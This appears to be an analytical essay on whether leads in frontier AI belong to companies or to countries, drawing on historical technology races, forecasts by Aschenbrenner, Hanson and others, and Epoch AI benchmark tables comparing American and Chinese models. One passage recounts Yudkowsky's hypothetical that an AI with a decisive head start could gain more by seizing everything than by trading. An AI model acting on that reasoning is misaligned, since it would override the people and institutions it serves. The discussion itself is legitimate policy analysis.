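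*Situational Awareness* also predicted that the United States would give away its whole advantage, because its laboratories were so easy to infiltrate that China could take the main algorithms and match American systems. Its chapter on security, "Lock Down the Labs", criticised AI companies for comparing their defences with those of ordinary start-ups rather than national defence projects. It argued that they could barely keep out amateur hackers, let alone China's Ministry of State Security. It considered the danger immediate because companies were already developing the ideas behind future systems, so waiting to protect the finished models would be too late.

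The two-country model illustrates his worry. If spies cut the time that home ideas take to reach foreign companies from nine months to three, while foreign ideas still take nine months to reach the home country, the best foreign company ends up 1.35 months ahead of the home country's leading company. This is because it gets ideas from the other country six months sooner than its rival does. A foreign country that published its work would gain much less, because its ideas would also reach the home country quickly.

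Many people doubt that stolen algorithms would be enough, because using them takes tacit knowledge. Aschenbrenner replied in a footnote that this knowledge has two layers. The bottom layer is the engineering skill needed for large training runs, which can be delicate and full of improvised fixes. He thought Chinese companies already had this skill, since they had trained large models. The top layer is the recipe, including the model's design and the rules for how performance grows with size. He thought someone could explain that in an hour's phone call.

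If he's right about the phone call, the recipe should reach a company across the street at least as easily as one in Beijing, which is bad for company leads. But that would also weaken one of the main reasons to expect ideas to spread locally, which is that know-how tends to stay near the people who have it when they can only pass it on by working together. If an hour's conversation is enough, one disloyal employee or one intercepted call could take the recipe abroad. The national lead would then depend much more on guards and secure computers than on where researchers live.

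Aschenbrenner thought China's other route was to build more computing power. In 2024 he estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip gave perhaps a third to a half as much performance for the money as an equivalent Nvidia chip, and he thought China could probably afford the difference. He also thought power limited the largest clusters more than chips did, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the entire capacity of the United States. On these assumptions, an American lead in compute would be insecure too, so the secrets would be the thing to protect.

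He warned readers against writing China off by recalling how far ahead OpenAI had looked when it released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and how strongly Google was competing a year and a half later. But both companies are Californian. Their example is evidence that a company can quickly lose its lead to a domestic rival, but we can learn little from it about how fast a company in another country could have caught up.

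Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a long lead partly so that it could pause to make sure its systems were safe. He thought that with a two-year lead it could stop for six months in the middle of a takeoff, but he expected it to race ahead if it had only two months. A country can use its lead this way only if it can get all its leading companies to pause. If one American company stops and another three weeks behind it carries on, the second company takes the lead and the country hasn't slowed down.

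Some of the political response Aschenbrenner hoped for has not come. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his dated forecasts, rates them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. It notes that commercial deals and looser export controls have gone against the security measures he expected.

### Past races between states

Bostrom looked for evidence on the length of leads in six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union regarded as strategically important. His dates, with the gaps he gave between first and second place, are:

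| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
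| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | Britain, 1979 |

The 36-month gap given for the fusion bomb doesn't match the dates listed beside it. It does match the Soviet test of November 1955, the first Soviet test of a full two-stage design like the American one. If the simpler Soviet bomb of 1953 counts, the gap was under a year instead of about three.

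The gaps average about 26 months but range from one month to five years. Bostrom called them very approximate and concluded only that a gap of a few months to a few years is typical. Every project in the table belonged to a state or worked for one, so we can't tell from these figures whether a company's lead would have been shorter. Still, one country can lead another by several years even when the follower has spies and knows that the project can succeed, which Bostrom listed among the usual reasons followers catch up.

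British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project as allies, while the Soviet Union had to rely on spies, yet the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years before Britain did. The money, factories and uranium were evidently harder to get than the knowledge. But the British missile listed in the table for 1968 seems to be Polaris, which Britain bought from the United States. Governments can easily share an advance if they both want to, so some of what looks like an American lead may be better described as a lead for the United States and its allies.

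The gap between first and second place also tends to be smaller when there are more contestants. If finishing times follow a bell curve, the expected gap is about 1.1 standard deviations with two contestants and about half that with ten. Bostrom made the general point in a note, adding that a given technology rarely has more than a handful of serious competitors. Only two countries were ever in contention for first place in his table. Countries may have longer leads than companies partly because fewer countries are in the race.

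Bostrom's older examples are closer to a lead shared by a whole country. By his account, China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years and made it a capital crime to reveal the technique or take silkworms abroad. Chinese producers must have learned the craft from one another. Europeans took more than a thousand years to learn to make porcelain. But Bostrom used these cases to show that lags have shrunk enormously over history, and nobody should expect lags this long in AI.

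He thought mathematical discoveries might resemble AI more closely than rockets do, because they need no new factories. By the early 1970s, British government cryptographers had found two of the most important ideas in public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. The government kept the ideas secret for several years, but it lost its lead when academics found them independently and announced them in 1976 and 1978. Border security could not have prevented this, and the two-country model leaves out independent discovery.

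How much a lead is worth depends on how long each stage of the takeoff lasts. Bostrom imagined an AI that takes nine months to go from human level to doing most of the work of improving itself, and then only three months to become vastly superhuman. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival's AI was doing most of that work, which he thought would be decisive. On this timetable, any lead of more than three months would let the leader finish before its rival reached that stage. In the two-country example, the leads over a home rival are all far too short. The ordinary national lead of 2.85 months is too short by only a few days, and the 4.05-month lead that comes with tight borders would be long enough.

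### One project or several

If a country's AI companies lose time by keeping secrets from one another, merging them might help. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considered this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Forethought called the analysis a rough note and was not confident in its conclusions.

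The main reason to expect a longer lead from a merged project is that it could use all the chips Western companies now divide between them, and so train larger models sooner. Forethought suggested that other effects might cancel out this advantage. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects could mean less innovation. China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the Americans down, for example with a blockade of Taiwan.

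The two-country example can include most of these effects, but not the pooled compute. If the home companies merge, one project finds all 70 ideas and doesn't have to wait for any of them, and its lead over the best foreign company rises from 2.85 months to 4.05. If bureaucracy then cuts its output to 55 ideas a month, the lead falls to 3.18 months. If the foreign companies also merge, with no loss of output, it falls to 2.65 months, slightly below the original 2.85. Pooled compute could easily outweigh a difference that small, so these results mostly support Forethought's view that the answer isn't obvious.

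The effect of a merger on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer separate systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would be a more tempting target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. Some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings rather than the number of companies, so a sufficiently large project could be easier to get into than several small ones. Forethought also pointed out that the government could provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them. On balance, it doubted that merging would make the United States much more likely to reach AGI before China.

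A longer lead wouldn't necessarily make anyone more careful either. In principle, a country that is further ahead can pause with less risk of being overtaken, so speeding up now might allow it to slow down later. But a government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically difficult to stop just when the danger was greatest.

Forethought tentatively concluded that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power. The government and the project would become closely entwined, and there would be no Western competitor with the expertise to expose abuses or a reason to sell the public a better product. The country would have its lead, but a small group inside it could end up controlling how that lead was used. Kokotajlo has the same worry about a company capturing the state, though in this case the state itself would have removed the competitors.

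Forethought suggested that a country with several AI projects make the leader sell some of its advances to the others. Under one proposal, the leading company would have to sell them the weights (the trained parameters) of models made with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one, which would limit how far ahead it could get. If only domestic companies could buy the weights, the effect would resemble a shorter home delay. In the two-country example, cutting that delay from three months to one reduces the lead over the home rival to 0.1 months and raises the lead over the best foreign company to 3.65 months. But every buyer would have to protect the weights, and foreign spies would have more places to steal them from.

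## The case that advances soon spread everywhere

A company or country can keep a lead only if something, such as secrecy or a border, stops its ideas from spreading. Hanson doubted in 2008 that anything would contain an AI's ideas for long, and more recent writers have raised the same doubt about countries.

### Why wouldn't it trade?

In November 2008, during a debate with Yudkowsky that they later published, Hanson asked why innovations discovered by one AI wouldn't soon spread to other AIs. He also asked why the first AI wouldn't trade on them instead of going to war.

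Hanson was thinking of how differently advances spread between species and between people. When our ancestors gained a useful change in the brain, they couldn't pass it to chimpanzees, because species don't exchange genes, so it could spread only as humans multiplied. But people talk and copy each other, so whoever first had a new farming method gained much less from it. Hanson wanted to know what would cut AIs off from one another as thoroughly as humans were cut off from chimpanzees.

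Yudkowsky argued that advances wouldn't spread easily because AIs with different designs couldn't easily use each other's improvements. He also argued that an AI with a decisive head start might get 10 units of whatever it valued by sharing its technology and trading, but 1,000 by taking everything. Hanson replied that large groups cooperate because fighting destroys the resources they want and because property rights let both sides gain. AIs would need such institutions to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have a reason not to wreck them. Yudkowsky's comparison applies only to an AI that is already strong enough to take everything, and an AI whose earlier discoveries had spread might never become that strong.

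### Many small gains

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it comes in a few large steps, and he thinks it rarely does. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that academic progress isn't lumpy in any field, judging by how often researchers cite each paper. His blog post *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) compared the fear that a single AI will conquer everything with Marx and Engels' prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. He wrote that most scholars no longer expect that, because smaller firms tend to be more efficient unless there is a particular reason to do everything in-house.

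He restated the view in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), writing that three things are each quite rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. One reader objected that the first two probably go together, since an AI that could improve itself would be both. If each of the three has a 1 in 20 chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 8,000. If the first two always come together, it is 1 in 400.

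In 2008 Hanson also distinguished an AI system's architecture (its most basic design) from its content (the many smaller things that make it useful). If progress comes mostly from content and developers share standards, the whole industry can grow very fast without one project getting far ahead. To break away, a project would need a series of deep insights that nobody else had. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, but he thought even that was nowhere near enough.

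He was right that AI developers would settle on similar designs. But he also called it pure fantasy to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and today's language models have got much further that way than he expected. In his defence, their data is mostly human writing, and he said that an AI would have to inherit much of what people already know.

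In this account, borders do little to stop advances from spreading. Hanson granted that differences in culture, language and standards often slow the spread of innovations, and all three usually differ more between San Francisco and Beijing than between two offices in San Francisco. But he also argued that innovation in each part of the world depends on advances everywhere else. A country that shut itself off would lose access to those advances. In the earlier two-country example, the home companies would lose the 30 ideas a month that come from abroad.

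If Hanson is right about small gains, national leads may be more likely. Aschenbrenner thought someone could explain the main recipe for a model in an hour's phone call, but nobody could explain a thousand small improvements that way. Suppose each researcher knows thirty of them. A competitor across town that hires ten researchers could learn up to 300, while a foreign company that manages to hire only one would learn 30. (A spy who copied the code might get nearly all of them at once.)

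Governments can also create a barrier by expecting a race. Hanson warned that any new technology becomes a "total tech war" once a large enough group believes it is one, because that group stops sharing. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen with technologies where one participant would pull ahead if nobody shared, but not if everyone did. He thought AI was worse, because one participant might be able to take over even after everyone had shared. But if AI is the milder kind, and American companies learn from each other while their government keeps the results from China, the group that pulls ahead could be a country.

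### Do ideas spread in time?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) argues that national leads in AI don't last. He is arguing against the belief that a country should drop its safety rules to win the AI race. Dropping them makes sense only if moving faster produces a lasting lead, and he thinks the lead would last months rather than decades. His reasons are falling costs, open releases, security breaches, researchers who move, and weak export controls.

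Abiri argues mainly from falling costs. Training a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost $4.6 million that year and $450,000 by 2022. Followers can therefore reach a given level for much less than the leader paid. But these figures also imply that a company with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach that level two years after the leader, even if it learned every cost-saving method on the same day. If its budget tripled every year, it would still be about a year behind. The leader can also use the cheaper methods and spend the savings on a better model.

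Open releases are stronger evidence against a national lead, because people in any country can download them. Abiri reports that developers released 65.7 percent of new foundation models (large general-purpose models) openly in 2023, up from 44.4 percent in 2022. But that share counts every model equally, so if the best three models were closed and the next hundred were open, almost all models would be open even though the leading developers had kept their secrets.

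His evidence on breaches is mixed. In 2023 an intruder obtained details of OpenAI's internal AI work. But he also counts incidents affecting hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users, which his sources describe as thefts of customer passwords. A competitor could not learn how to train a model from those passwords.

He is also right that confidentiality agreements don't stop researchers from using their general skill in a new job. His main figure is that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China, but it doesn't show where they took their knowledge afterwards. If many of them moved to American companies and stayed, the United States gained from it. He also cites a survey in which a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the past year. If most of those moves were within one country, ideas would spread there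 first, as we would expect if leads belong to countries.

Abiri cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had hurt innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But patent counts don't measure how many good chips a Chinese AI company can buy. DeepSeek's success with restricted chips is better evidence for his view, though the company might have done better with more chips.

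As the two-country example showed, a country can stay ahead even if all its ideas eventually get out. To show that nobody keeps a lead, Abiri would need to show that ideas reach foreigners about as fast as they reach domestic rivals, or that foreigners find as many ideas of their own.

He acknowledges that giving up some safety for a one-year lead might be rational if the lead brought decisive benefits. That is a large concession, because people who worry about takeoff think a lead of even a few months could be decisive. His argument is much stronger against a country's hope of leading in ordinary commercial AI for twenty years.

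### Ding on putting inventions to use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, also doubts that inventing something first decides which country gets ahead. But he thinks countries can differ for decades in how well they use the same invention. He argues this in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which the publisher Tim O'Reilly has summarised.

General-purpose technologies, such as steam engines, electricity and computers, are useful in almost every part of the economy. Ding argues that the country that gains most from them is the one that puts them to use fastest and most widely, wherever they were invented. He thinks what he calls the leading-sector model misses this. On that model, a country rises by dominating invention in a fast-growing new industry, such as steel or semiconductors, and collecting the profits.

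Electricity shows why this can take so long. As O'Reilly retells the economist Paul David's account, factories first replaced their steam engine with one giant electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. Productivity barely rose. The gains came decades later, when engineers gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the flow of work. *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* quotes Ding as saying that more than five decades passed before the key electrical innovations significantly changed manufacturing productivity. Workers had to learn new skills, factories had to reorganise, and central power stations needed the steam turbine.

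Someone has to do this work in each factory, so the country needs many people who understand the technology reasonably well. In the passage O'Reilly quotes, Ding writes that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter." Ding calls the institutions that produce these engineers skill infrastructure. Universities and training programmes train them in large numbers. Common standards let an engineer use in one factory what she learned in another, and links between universities and industry help researchers learn what users need.

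One of Ding's cases is the competition between the United States and Japan. In the 1980s Japan led in semiconductors, consumer electronics and computer hardware, and many people expected these industries to decide who would be the next economic leader. But Japan didn't overtake the United States. According to Schneider and Mittelsteadt, Ding thinks this was because the United States trained more of the hardware and software engineers it needed and attracted skilled people from abroad, so computers spread through its whole economy. O'Reilly thinks American companies did this mainly through software.

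Japan also had a financial crash in the early 1990s and about half as many people as the United States, so we can't tell from this case how much the engineers mattered. Ding's account of chemistry in the late nineteenth century separates invention from use more clearly. Germany led in discoveries, but the United States trained more chemical engineers, who applied European discoveries in many industries.

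If Ding is right, the country with the best AI models can still fall behind one that adopts AI faster. Suppose country A develops a new kind of AI and country B gets it a year later. A takes ten years to put it to use in half its firms, while B takes five. B reaches that point six years after the invention, four years before A does. A's companies could have the best models throughout, but B would get more out of AI. If A were the faster adopter, it could fall a year behind in models and still be well ahead in using them.

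B needs reliable access to the models. American chemical engineers could keep using a German discovery once they understood it, but a company that uses AI on someone else's servers can lose access overnight. Open-weight models avoid this problem if they are good enough for the job.

Ding's theory is about the growth of whole economies, usually over decades. But a few hundred people might be enough to use a powerful AI for hacking or weapons design, without waiting for every factory and hospital to reorganise. In a takeoff lasting a year or two, the ordinary engineers he emphasises might make a difference too late. They could matter more than which company has the best model if AI spreads through the economy at anything like the pace of electricity.

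### Chips and teams

Someone who thinks leads belong to countries can accept that ideas cross borders quickly and still argue that chip supply chains don't. In the 2008 debate, while writing about nanotechnology, Yudkowsky imagined sending a modern computer and its software back to 1950. He guessed that even the Soviet Union couldn't use it to take over the world, because computing depends on a supply chain of chip factories. Similarly, a country could know exactly how to train a frontier model but lack the chips to do it.

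In 2023, Schneider and Mittelsteadt expected any American lead in algorithms to be brief because hiring, spying and open-source work would spread advances. They thought hardware was harder to copy, and noted that China had struggled to turn blueprints into a commercial jet. But they also doubted that the hardware lead would last. Chinese companies could smuggle chips or rent them in foreign data centres, and Schneider and Mittelsteadt thought China was perhaps a year or two from making chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's. In 2025, Abiri still put American AI computing capacity at about ten times China's.

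At the rate costs fell between 2020 and 2022, a follower with a tenth of the compute would be one or two years behind, even if it had all the leader's ideas. Epoch AI measured an average Chinese lag of only seven months. Methods may have improved faster since 2022, or Chinese companies may have saved effort by copying American models. The calculation is too crude to establish how long the lead should be, but it does show that free movement of ideas wouldn't remove it.

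Skilled teams are easier to move than chip factories. Researchers can emigrate one at a time, or a foreign company can open an office where they already live. Schneider and Mittelsteadt mention that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, started in AI at a Chinese company's laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Such a laboratory can hire the same local researchers as its American competitors. Moving a whole team that has learned to run large training jobs together is harder, but a company abroad can build its own over time.

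Finished chips can also cross borders easily if governments allow it. A lead that rests mainly on American companies' access to better chips could shrink quickly if Washington allowed sales of those chips to China.

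## How long leads have lasted between companies and between countries

If leads belong to countries, a company's domestic rivals should catch up with it much sooner than its foreign rivals do. The models released since 2023 are enough to check this, at least for the United States and China.

### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI calculates the ECI from more than fifty benchmarks. It runs some of them itself and takes other results from developers. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

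One way to convert a gap in points into months is to divide it by the speed of progress. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so gaining one point takes about 26 days. Non-reasoning models had been improving by 6 points a year. At that pace a 3-point gap would have taken six months to close, but now it takes about eleven weeks.

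Epoch AI uses a different method for its own estimate of the gap between the United States and China. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and calculates how long the United States has had a better one. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with a score of 157.33. The American record had passed that score in early March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55), so China was 4.4 months behind. No Chinese company beat Kimi K3 in the next six weeks, and by 1 September the gap had grown to almost six months. The gap always grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, then shrinks suddenly.

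A lead is easier to interpret in months than in points because months measure how long a follower would have to wait to reach the leader's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 also prefers to measure the gap by how long one country takes to develop what the other already has, and judges capability by how long people take to do the tasks a model can do.

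### Seven weeks and seven months

GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Using data up to June 2026, Epoch AI found that the models that have led since then stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

Later data barely change the median. In the September 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the top spot on 9 June and still held it on 1 September, 84 days later. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch AI's page on that model lists its score as 167, compared with 162.5 for Fable 5.

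Chinese models have trailed American ones by much longer. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months for 2023 to 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Applying the same method to the September 2026 scores gives an average of about six months for January to August 2026, with a range of 4.4 to 7.7 months.

A company's lead can last longer than the seven weeks a model spends at the top, so comparing that figure with the seven months for countries can understate how long companies lead. A model's time at the top ends when any other model beats it, even one from the same company. GPT-5 lost the top spot after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, also from OpenAI, when no rival had caught up with either. In eight of the seventeen changes at the top between GPT-4 and Fable 5, a company beat its own model.

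The seven-month figure measures how far behind the follower is, while the seven-week figure measures time at the top. Measured by time at the top, the American lead has lasted more than three years and continues.

### The record by company

Counting by company removes the cases in which a company replaced its own model. These are the companies that held the record, using the scores in the September 2026 edition:

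| Company | Took the record | Lost the record | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
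| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | After 1 September 2026 | At least 84 |

OpenAI held the record for about 80 percent of the whole period, including seven months in 2025 with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The median completed run lasted twelve weeks. OpenAI's last three runs each lasted around six or seven months, while no completed run by another company lasted more than twelve weeks.

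A company can hold the record for a long time with a very small lead. In July 2025, a month after OpenAI released o3-pro, xAI released Grok 4, which scored 0.6 points lower. OpenAI kept the record, but its lead over xAI equaled about two weeks of progress at the current rate.

The order can also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. In its June 2026 edition, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Fable 5 scored 161.0, so OpenAI still held the record. In the September edition, Fable 5 was ahead by 162.5 to 161.7. Epoch AI had added more results and refitted the scores, but neither model had changed.

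### How long rivals take to catch up

To compare companies with countries fairly, we can take each record-setting model and ask how long it took another American company to match it, and how long it took a Chinese one. Epoch AI doesn't publish these waits, but the release dates and scores in Epoch AI's September table are enough to calculate them. The next table gives each wait in months, first by the one-point rule and then by requiring an equal or higher score:

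| Record model | American rival, within one point | American rival, equal or higher | Chinese rival, within one point | Chinese rival, equal or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 18.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| o1-mini | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
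| o1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| o3 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | 1.0 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.8 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.3 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2.8 | 3.2 | Over 5.9 | Over 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 1.5 | 1.5 | Over 4.3 | Over 4.3 |

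The median wait for another American company to catch up was a month and a half by the one-point rule, or just over three months for an equal or higher score. For a Chinese company it was about six months by either rule, which is two to four times as long. The difference is real, but much smaller than it seemed from the figures of seven weeks and seven months.

We can also calculate the leading company's lead day by day, as Epoch AI does for countries. From January to August 2026, the leader was on average four weeks ahead of the next company by the one-point rule, and a little over two months ahead if catching up requires an equal score. The next company was always American. The best Chinese company was about six months behind the leader by either rule.

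The row for o3 shows how much the choice of rule can matter. In Epoch AI's December 2025 edition, o3 scored 146.76, and xAI passed it twelve weeks later with Grok 4, which scored 147.42. The best Chinese model in that edition, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max from September 2025, scored 145.28. In the September 2026 edition, Grok 4 is 0.15 points below o3, so the first American rival to match or beat o3 is Gemini 3 Pro, released four months after Grok 4. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, also comes within one point of o3 in the later edition, at 0.95 points below.

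None of these differences is larger than the margin of error. In the September edition, the 90 percent interval runs from 145.3 to 148.5 for both o3 and Grok 4, and from 143.6 to 147.5 for Kimi K2 Thinking. An interval of about 3 points corresponds to nearly three months of progress, so any row of the table could be wrong by months. In the December edition, Qwen3-Max's interval reached 153.2, so a Chinese company could have matched o3 by then.

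Another American company came first in every case but one, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one row. But the table's rows are not all independent. For example, Gemini 3 Pro was the first model from another American company to equal any of four successive OpenAI records.

The exception is o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models. DeepSeek passed it with R1 on 20 January 2025, before any American company except OpenAI. Google DeepMind came within a point of o1-mini the next day, and Anthropic passed it five weeks later. Reasoning was probably the most important new method of the period, and a Chinese company had it as soon as OpenAI's American rivals did. This is only one case, but it counts against the view that big ideas spread locally first.

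When one company quickly overtakes another, that isn't evidence that it learned from the other. OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini 2.5 Pro after 22 days, but OpenAI had announced o3 three months before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, so the two companies must have been working in parallel. They may have been close because they had shared ideas earlier, hired from the same pool of researchers, or had similar numbers of chips.

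### How many companies hold the American lead?

If the lead belongs to the country, it should survive the loss of the leading company. We can test this roughly by deleting OpenAI's models from the September table. The average American lead over China from January to August 2026 then falls from six months to three and a half. China would have held the record for 35 days in early 2025, between the releases of R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another American company would have held it for the rest of the period since March 2023.

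This calculation can't account for what other companies learned from OpenAI. Without o1 to show that reasoning models worked, DeepSeek might have taken longer to build R1, and Anthropic might have taken longer to build its own reasoning model. But the calculation suggests that the American lead has not been OpenAI's alone.

It has recently depended on only two companies, though. These were the best scores by company on 1 September 2026:

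| Company | Country | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 |
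| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 |

The six companies below OpenAI are within about two points of one another, less than the margin of error, and being American has given Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta no visible advantage over the Chinese companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI disappeared, the American lead would disappear too. (Gemini 3.7 Flash belongs to Google's smaller, cheaper line of models, so its score may understate what Google can do.)

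The spread of know-how alone doesn't easily explain this, given where the companies are. Meta has its headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, so it can exchange staff with OpenAI and Anthropic much more easily than Moonshot can, and it has far more money. If ideas spread quickly through the Bay Area and companies could use them at once, Meta should be closer to the leaders. Either the most valuable ideas don't spread that easily, or a company needs something besides the ideas to use them well.

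Other countries are further behind. Medium 3.5, which the French company Mistral released in April 2026, scores about the same as o1 did sixteen months earlier, in December 2024. France has access to American chips and plenty of researchers, so a company can be far behind even without the export controls that restrict Chinese companies.

### "Effectively closed" or eight months?

Other organisations disagree widely about the gap between the United States and China. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the gap between the two countries' top models has almost completely closed. It puts the lead of Anthropic's best model at 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that the best Chinese model it had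 tested was about eight months behind.

Stanford's 2.7 percent is a difference in ratings on Arena (also called LMArena), a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The ratings work like the chess ratings that Kokotajlo applied to countries. If the American model had a rating of 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead would be about 40 points, and it would win about 56 percent of votes.

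The 2.7 percent lead has little meaning as a percentage, because Arena's ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, each model would still win just as often, but the lead would shrink to 1.6 percent. Converting the lead into months would also require knowing how fast the ratings rise.

People's votes also measure something different from a model's ability to do difficult work. Someone who asks for a recipe or a short email may like both answers and choose by tone or layout. Two models can be nearly equal on such requests even if only one can find a subtle fault in a large program. The votes may be the better measure for a company selling a chatbot, but they are a poor guide to who would be ahead in a takeoff.

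It is also unclear whether a Chinese model has ever led on Arena. Business Today quotes Stanford as writing that American and Chinese models "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". However, as of its last update, State of AI Report had found Chinese models in Arena's top five but none in first place. Stanford may be counting near-ties, such as the one between DeepSeek-R1 and the best American model in February 2025.

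CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it used a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

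CAISI rescaled its capability scores so that every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the benchmark:

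| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
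| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% |

The mathematics tests can't separate the models well because both get nearly everything right. The gap is much wider on PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI used as held-out tests whose questions developers shouldn't have been able to train on. A model may do well on a public benchmark because its developer trained it on similar problems or because the questions leaked into its training data. But the cybersecurity tasks came from a public platform and showed the widest gap of all, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation and difficulty must matter too.

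On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, according to CAISI. But DeepSeek's technical paper, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, put V4 three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI says it committed to its own benchmarks before seeing the results, which matters because readers might suspect an American government body of choosing tests unflattering to a Chinese competitor.

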